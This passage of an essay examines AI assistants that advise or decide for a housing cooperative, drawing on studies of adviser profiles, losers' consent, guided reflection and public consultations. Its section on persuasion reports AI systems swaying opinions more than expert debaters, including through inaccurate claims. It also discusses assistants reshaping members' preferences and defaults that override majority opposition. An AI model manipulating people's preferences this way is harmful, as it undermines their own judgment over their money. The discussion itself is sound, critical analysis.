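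An inaccurate profile of a participant's preferences led to worse rankings than no profile at all. When the adviser had captured more than half of a participant's preferences, the participant's ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the expert's. When it hadn't, the correlation was −0.23, compared with 0.11 for participants whose adviser had no profile. Participants barely noticed whether the adviser had a profile, rating both kinds almost equally on whether "the advisor understands my needs". They were also more willing to use an adviser with an extroverted personality than a conscientious one, although their rankings were, if anything, further from the expert's after talking to the extroverted one.

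The experiment was small, its participants were role-playing, and current models are far more capable than Llama-3.1 8B, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to what a cooperative would get today. People may still be unable to recognise a bad adviser, because they have little experience with investments.

Errors in profiles add up in a group. If each of nine members had three key preferences and the assistant captured 70% of them, it would miss or misread about eight of the 27. A single error can also change the decision for everyone. Suppose the assistant records the boldest household's risk tolerance in the wind project as 20,000 euros instead of 70,000. The group's total falls from 100,000 to 50,000, and the project's apparent value falls from about 3,000 euros to minus 9,700. The assistant would then advise all three households to reject a project that suits them.

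Members can also cause this error on purpose. Under proportional shares, each household would prefer a somewhat smaller share of the wind project than it gets. The most cautious household values its share at 300 euros, but would value a little over half of that share at about 570. So each household has a reason to sound more cautious than it is, and if they all do, the project will look too risky for the group.

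It would help if every member checked her own profile in terms of money. "Moderately aggressive" is hard to verify, but a member can say whether she would accept an even chance of gaining 10,000 euros or losing 5,000. She should answer before she knows which investment is under discussion, so that she has less idea which answer would serve her.

### After the investment

Investors also need advice after they buy, particularly when prices fall. *SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulates such advice using records of about 2,000 Chinese investment funds from 2021 to 2026. Its simulated investors consult an adviser when unsure, then buy, sell or hold. The researchers adjusted the investors' behaviour to resemble overall patterns among 7,199 real users. They ran each investor through the same market with and without the adviser to isolate the adviser's effect.

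In a study where language models played the investors, accurate, personalised and compliant answers didn't necessarily lead to proportionally better results over time. A balanced and correct answer can still make a nervous investor more inclined to sell at a loss. The study is weaker evidence than a trial with real savers, but it supports judging an adviser by what its clients do next as well as by what it tells them.

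Members of a group also won't all become nervous at the same time. If the cooperative's bond fund loses a tenth of its value, two households may want to sell while the others want to wait. An assistant that reassures or alarms them in separate conversations could widen the split. If one household withdraws its money, the others have to bear a larger share of any later loss than they agreed to. The sharing rule should therefore state in advance when a member may withdraw, at what price, and who takes over her part of the risk.

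## Advising a group and deciding for it

An investment adviser leaves the decision to the people who own the money, but the cooperative could give its assistant more power. It could let the assistant buy something unless members object within two weeks, or let it sign the contract itself. Suppose the assistant counts first choices and selects the solar panels, which four members rated 10 and five rated 0. What would justify this result depends on what the assistant does with it.

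| Power | What the assistant does | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tells members that the panels have the most first choices | The statement is true and doesn't mislead |
| Proposal | Recommends the panels and puts them to a vote | Counting first choices is a sensible way to pick a proposal, from a fair list of plans |
| Default | Orders the panels in two weeks unless members object | Silence really means agreement |
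| Binding decision | Orders the panels | Members authorised this in advance, within limits, and someone answers for the result |

As information, the statement only needs to add that the panels would lose a straight vote against either rival. The proposal is harder to defend because most of the group gave the panels a zero, but the five can vote it down.

A default is riskier than it looks because opponents may not respond in time. Suppose it takes five objections to stop the order, and each of the five opponents has a 60% chance of reading the notice and replying in time. All five will do so only about 8% of the time, so the panels will usually go ahead despite majority opposition. If one objection can force a vote, the chance of a vote is about 99%. The 60% may be too high, since Habermolt's users rarely corrected what their AI representatives had written.

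If the assistant's decision is binding, five households pay for a plan they rated at zero, with no chance to stop it. Only an earlier agreement could justify that, and it needs to be stricter when the purchase is larger or harder to undo. The cooperative might sensibly let its assistant spend 500 euros on an urgent repair. Even when the assistant formally needs the members' approval, it is in effect deciding for them if they approve every proposal without reading it.

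### The case for delegation

The argument from scale has three premises: groups decide better, and losers accept the result more readily, when members exchange reasons; large groups can't do this without help; and software can provide that help at little extra cost per person. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, give evidence for all three. For example, citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 participants, and the cost of running a language model of a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

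The premises are plausible, but they don't imply that a group should delegate its decisions to software. Enríquez and colleagues want software to summarise what people write, moderate their discussions and prompt them to reflect, all of which it can do without reaching conclusions for them. A group of nine is also too small to have the problem of scale.

Small groups run short of time, and members who are too busy to study a decision will probably make it badly. An assistant can study it for them. Cooperatives already leave daily business to a managing agent to save members' time. But delegation saves time only if members stop checking everything, and their checks make it safe. The case for delegation is therefore strongest for decisions that are small, frequent and easy to reverse.

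A third argument for letting the assistant decide is that people shouldn't decide matters in which they have a stake. Every household has a stake in the 90,000 euros, while the assistant doesn't own a flat. But an assistant without a stake may still favour its maker or the chair, and even an impartial one would have to pick a voting rule. These problems make impartiality a better reason to let software count the votes than to let it decide.

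### The case against delegation

People often agree to a procedure before they know its result, as when they accept arbitration or join a cooperative with statutes. The objection that an assistant may not commit a member's money, because she must consent and can't consent to a decision she hasn't seen, therefore overstates what consent requires. But advance consent covers only what members could reasonably foresee. If the assistant's maker replaces the underlying model, members who authorised the assistant earlier may be relying on a system they never agreed to. Their consent should name the system, the kinds of decision and a spending limit, and they should be able to withdraw it.

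Another objection is that someone must be able to explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences. Members can't sue software or vote it out of office. The usual reply is that a person, such as the treasurer, can sign each decision. This works if she has the time and information to refuse. If she signs fifty recommendations a month without reading them, her signature gives members no extra protection, though they can still blame her.

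Enríquez and colleagues argue that people who have to justify themselves to each other change their minds and come to understand their opponents, and that they lose these benefits when a machine makes the decision for them. They conclude that language models should be kept at a distance from formal democratic decisions. This argument is persuasive for a public deciding how to care for its elderly, but much less so for a cooperative choosing an electricity tariff. It also leaves room for AI that gets people to reason more.

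These arguments support using assistants widely to provide information and proposals, but only narrowly to set defaults or make binding decisions. The decision about the 90,000 euros is poorly suited to delegation because it is large, rare and hard to undo, and nine people can meet to make it.

### Whether losers accept the result

Even when members decide for themselves, some won't get the outcome they wanted. Political scientists call it losers' consent when those people still accept the decision as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could strengthen this consent by showing losers the experiences behind other people's views.

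An AI interviewer talked with participants for about 45 minutes about their lives and their opinions on work. A language model then predicted how strongly each person would support a proposal and picked out the relevant parts of the interview. Participants saw a chart with a figure for each interviewee, placed by predicted support. They had to open three profiles, of people with low, medium and high support, and could listen to recordings of those people describing their experiences. The predictions matched interviewees' stated positions 82% of the time on average.

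The experiment divided 181 participants in the United States into four groups. One group had the interview and saw the chart, one had only the interview, one saw only the chart, and one had neither. All participants voted on three proposals, including a minimum wage of 30 dollars an hour, and then answered questions about trust, fairness and the other participants. The researchers always displayed the result that the participant had opposed, so everyone lost every vote. They also selected the profiles on the chart so that average support matched that result.

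Seeing the chart raised participants' trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and their understanding of how the decision was made by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision, the measure closest to losers' consent, rose by 0.34, though the evidence for this increase was weaker (p = 0.06). Participants' positions on the policies hardly changed, so they seem to have become more accepting of the decision without agreeing with it more. The interview made people feel more heard but had no clear effect on trust.

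The gain in trust was much smaller, about 0.18, among people who had given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and reacted worse to losing. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers recruited new people for the groups without an interview. If the explanation is right, the gain may also be small in the cooperative, whose members are far more invested than anyone in the study.

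The group with neither interview nor chart saw little more than a verdict, so almost any explanation might have helped. Some participants suspected that the percentages weren't real, and one was reassured by hearing their own recording on the chart. The recordings were genuine, but the researchers had staged the result. An honest chart can help losers accept a fair decision, but a chart like this can also lead people to trust a decision that doesn't deserve it.

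In follow-up interviews, participants asked for the vote count, the reasons behind the result and a chance to revise the proposal or vote again. Several didn't consider "the majority supported it" a reason. The cooperative could meet most of these requests with one page of text. It could also let the member on the fourth floor make a short recording about the stairs, and let the fund supporters explain why they fear for their savings. Members would have to volunteer for this, because their neighbours would recognise them.

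### A chatbot that only asks questions

An AI system can also help before a group discusses anything, without suggesting what the group should want. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one policy by text: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for low-income people), or letting the police use live facial recognition.

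Beforehand, participants spent seven minutes in one of three ways. Some talked to a chatbot that asked them to state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral, and it told anyone who asked for facts to look them up. It therefore had even less power than an assistant that supplies information.

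A language model scored the discussions on seven aspects of quality, such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, which means about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected in writing. Compared with the video, writing alone did not detectably improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions.

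The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start, where it was 0.38. This is encouraging for the cooperative, whose members disagree. The chatbot also doesn't seem to have pushed people towards a particular view. By the end, participants' positions had moved by similar amounts in all three conditions, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. Those who used the chatbot had done more of their reconsidering before the discussion began.

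The same model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to a style it had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of a different model and with human judgments of 108 messages, and found good agreement. They measured the quality of the discussions, not of any decision, and they warn that ordinary chatbots, which companies build to answer questions, may not have the same effect. A cooperative could still try this before a meeting, since it takes only seven minutes per member.

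### Advisers that change what members want

An assistant that serves members' preferences can find a plan that fits those preferences or change the preferences to fit a plan. Both count as success if its maker judges it by how satisfied members say they are. Members should reconsider their preferences when they learn something relevant, so a change of mind isn't a fault in itself. But it is hard to tell good advice from successful persuasion, especially when the assistant persuades by supplying information.

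In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how strong such persuasion can be in four experiments with 6,923 people. Most participants discussed British policy questions with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for the debaters. Coaching the debaters didn't significantly improve their results. In a separate fundraising test, where each person could give up to a pound, an AI system raised 21 pence more per person than a neutral conversation, and professional canvassers raised 7 pence more than that same baseline.

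The AI systems lost their lead over the debaters only when the researchers limited them to human message lengths and writing speeds. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Listeners mostly could not tell when claims were inaccurate.

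An effect of this size could easily decide the cooperative's vote. Thirteen points out of 100 is about 1.3 points on the members' ten-point scale. The lift leads the bond fund by 56 points to 54 when the assistant adds up the scores, so the fund would take the lead if the assistant persuaded two of the seven members who don't support it to score it 1.3 points higher.

The AI systems' effect on opinions also faded, shrinking from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Even if the assistant had persuaded all seven members, a similar fade in its effect on their scores would put the lift ahead again, but only after the money had gone into the fund.

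These figures probably overstate the danger from an ordinary assistant, because Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI systems to persuade and because people may hold firmer views about their own homes than about public policy. But a seller or a chair could give an assistant the same instruction. The cooperative could require short messages, have the assistant present all three plans at equal length, and record members' scores before and after they talk to it.

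A warning might also help, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) finds that a chatbot persuades people less when they know it is trying to persuade them. But such a warning may also lead people to discount good information, because almost 96% of that chatbot's claims passed the researchers' accuracy test. The warning also depends on someone disclosing the intention to persuade.

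### What public trials show

Public bodies have mostly used AI to gather and organise what people say. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes a trial of Waves, a method of public participation that the think tank Demos developed with partners. Between September 2025 and March 2026, residents of the London borough discussed what they wanted from adult social care. More than 1,200 people submitted priorities online. A panel of 41, chosen to be broadly representative, then discussed these priorities with experts and suggested actions. More than 550 residents commented on the results, and 30 panel members returned to agree on a final list of expectations.

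One of the platforms had an algorithm that predicted how residents would vote on ideas they hadn't seen, but Camden used none of its predictions because it couldn't resolve some technical questions with the supplier. The panel chose its own threshold for consensus, 73%, and every part of the final list passed with 83% to 97% support. That agreement is less impressive given that 11 of the 41 panel members hadn't returned and some of the expectations, such as treating others with kindness, are hard to oppose. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), a report on the policy findings, also cautions that a lack of time and the limits of the platform weakened an earlier ranking of the panel's ideas.

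The panel could only make proposals. In a cabinet paper also called *We Care* (2026), officials asked the council's leaders to "note" the expectations and use them in later plans. The officials credited the high turnout largely to outreach through local groups, and said the council still prefers in-person or hybrid participation to fully digital methods.

Waves also tried small discussions without a human facilitator, in which software nudged people who hadn't spoken. According to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, between 83% and 93% of participants felt able to share their views in these sessions. But some quieter people still said almost nothing, and Demos remains undecided about doing without facilitators.

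The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, the broadest review so far, analyses 50 uses of AI in 22 countries. A related policy brief from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) sorts these uses into nine types, including summarising comments, translating and answering questions. AI doesn't make the decision in any of the nine. In Cambridge, an AI tool roughly halved the time staff needed to analyse a consultation, and in Finland more than 18,000 people took part in a consultation through an AI-supported platform. These results show that AI can save work and help a consultation reach many people, but not that the decisions were better or that people on the losing side accepted them.

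Evidence on whether people want AI in this role is mixed. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, particularly if they were already sceptical of AI. The survey didn't show them what such a system produces, whereas Fulay and colleagues' interviewees had used one. Those interviewees accepted AI for collecting and summarising views but not for making the final decision. However, people who join a trial are probably more open to the technology than those who stay away.

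In *Public dialogue on AI in local government*, from the University of Cambridge's ai@cam project, residents of Cambridgeshire said their conditions for AI were independent testing, a human alternative, and a role in setting priorities and monitoring the systems. A human alternative matters especially in a cooperative, because members who dislike the assistant can't simply stay out of a decision they have to live with.

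### What each safeguard can catch

Visible reasoning helps most when members can redo the work themselves. The assistant should show each score, the voting rule, the forecasts and their sources, so that members can spot a wrong number or a doubtful assumption, such as that electricity prices will keep rising. A written explanation is weaker protection, and a long one may persuade members by its length alone. Visible reasoning also won't reveal a plan the assistant never considered.

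A right to contest decisions can catch errors that only the affected person would recognise, such as a profile that wrongly lists her as not minding the stairs. An objection is useful only if it pauses the decision and goes to a person with the power to change it. If the assistant judges complaints about itself, it may repeat the original mistake. The right also doesn't help members who never check for errors.

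Goals can also stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. If last year's resolution to cut energy bills expires after twelve months, members have to decide whether they still want it, and until they renew it, the assistant can inform them but can't act on it. An expiry date may also let members reconsider a goal they adopted under the influence of a persuasive assistant, because much of that influence could have worn off by the renewal vote. Letting the goal expire won't recover money they have already spent on it, though. Some commitments shouldn't expire this way, such as the promise to the bank to keep a reserve. Nor should any rule that protects a minority from serious harm, because a majority could then remove the protection just by failing to renew it.

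If members vote on the aggregation rule, neither the assistant nor whoever configured it can choose the rule that gives the result they want. Camden's panel did something similar when it set its own threshold. In the cooperative, the same threshold would require seven votes out of nine. The lift would reach that threshold against the fund but not against the panels, so members would also need to agree on what happens when no plan passes.

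Voting on the rule helps only if it happens before anyone has scored a plan. Otherwise, members can vote for whichever rule selects the plan they prefer. Suppose the nine members already know one another's scores. The four panel supporters will vote for plurality, the only one of the six rules that selects the panels. The three lift supporters will vote for a rule that selects the lift, and the two fund supporters will vote for maximin. Plurality then wins with four of the nine votes, and the cooperative gets the panels.
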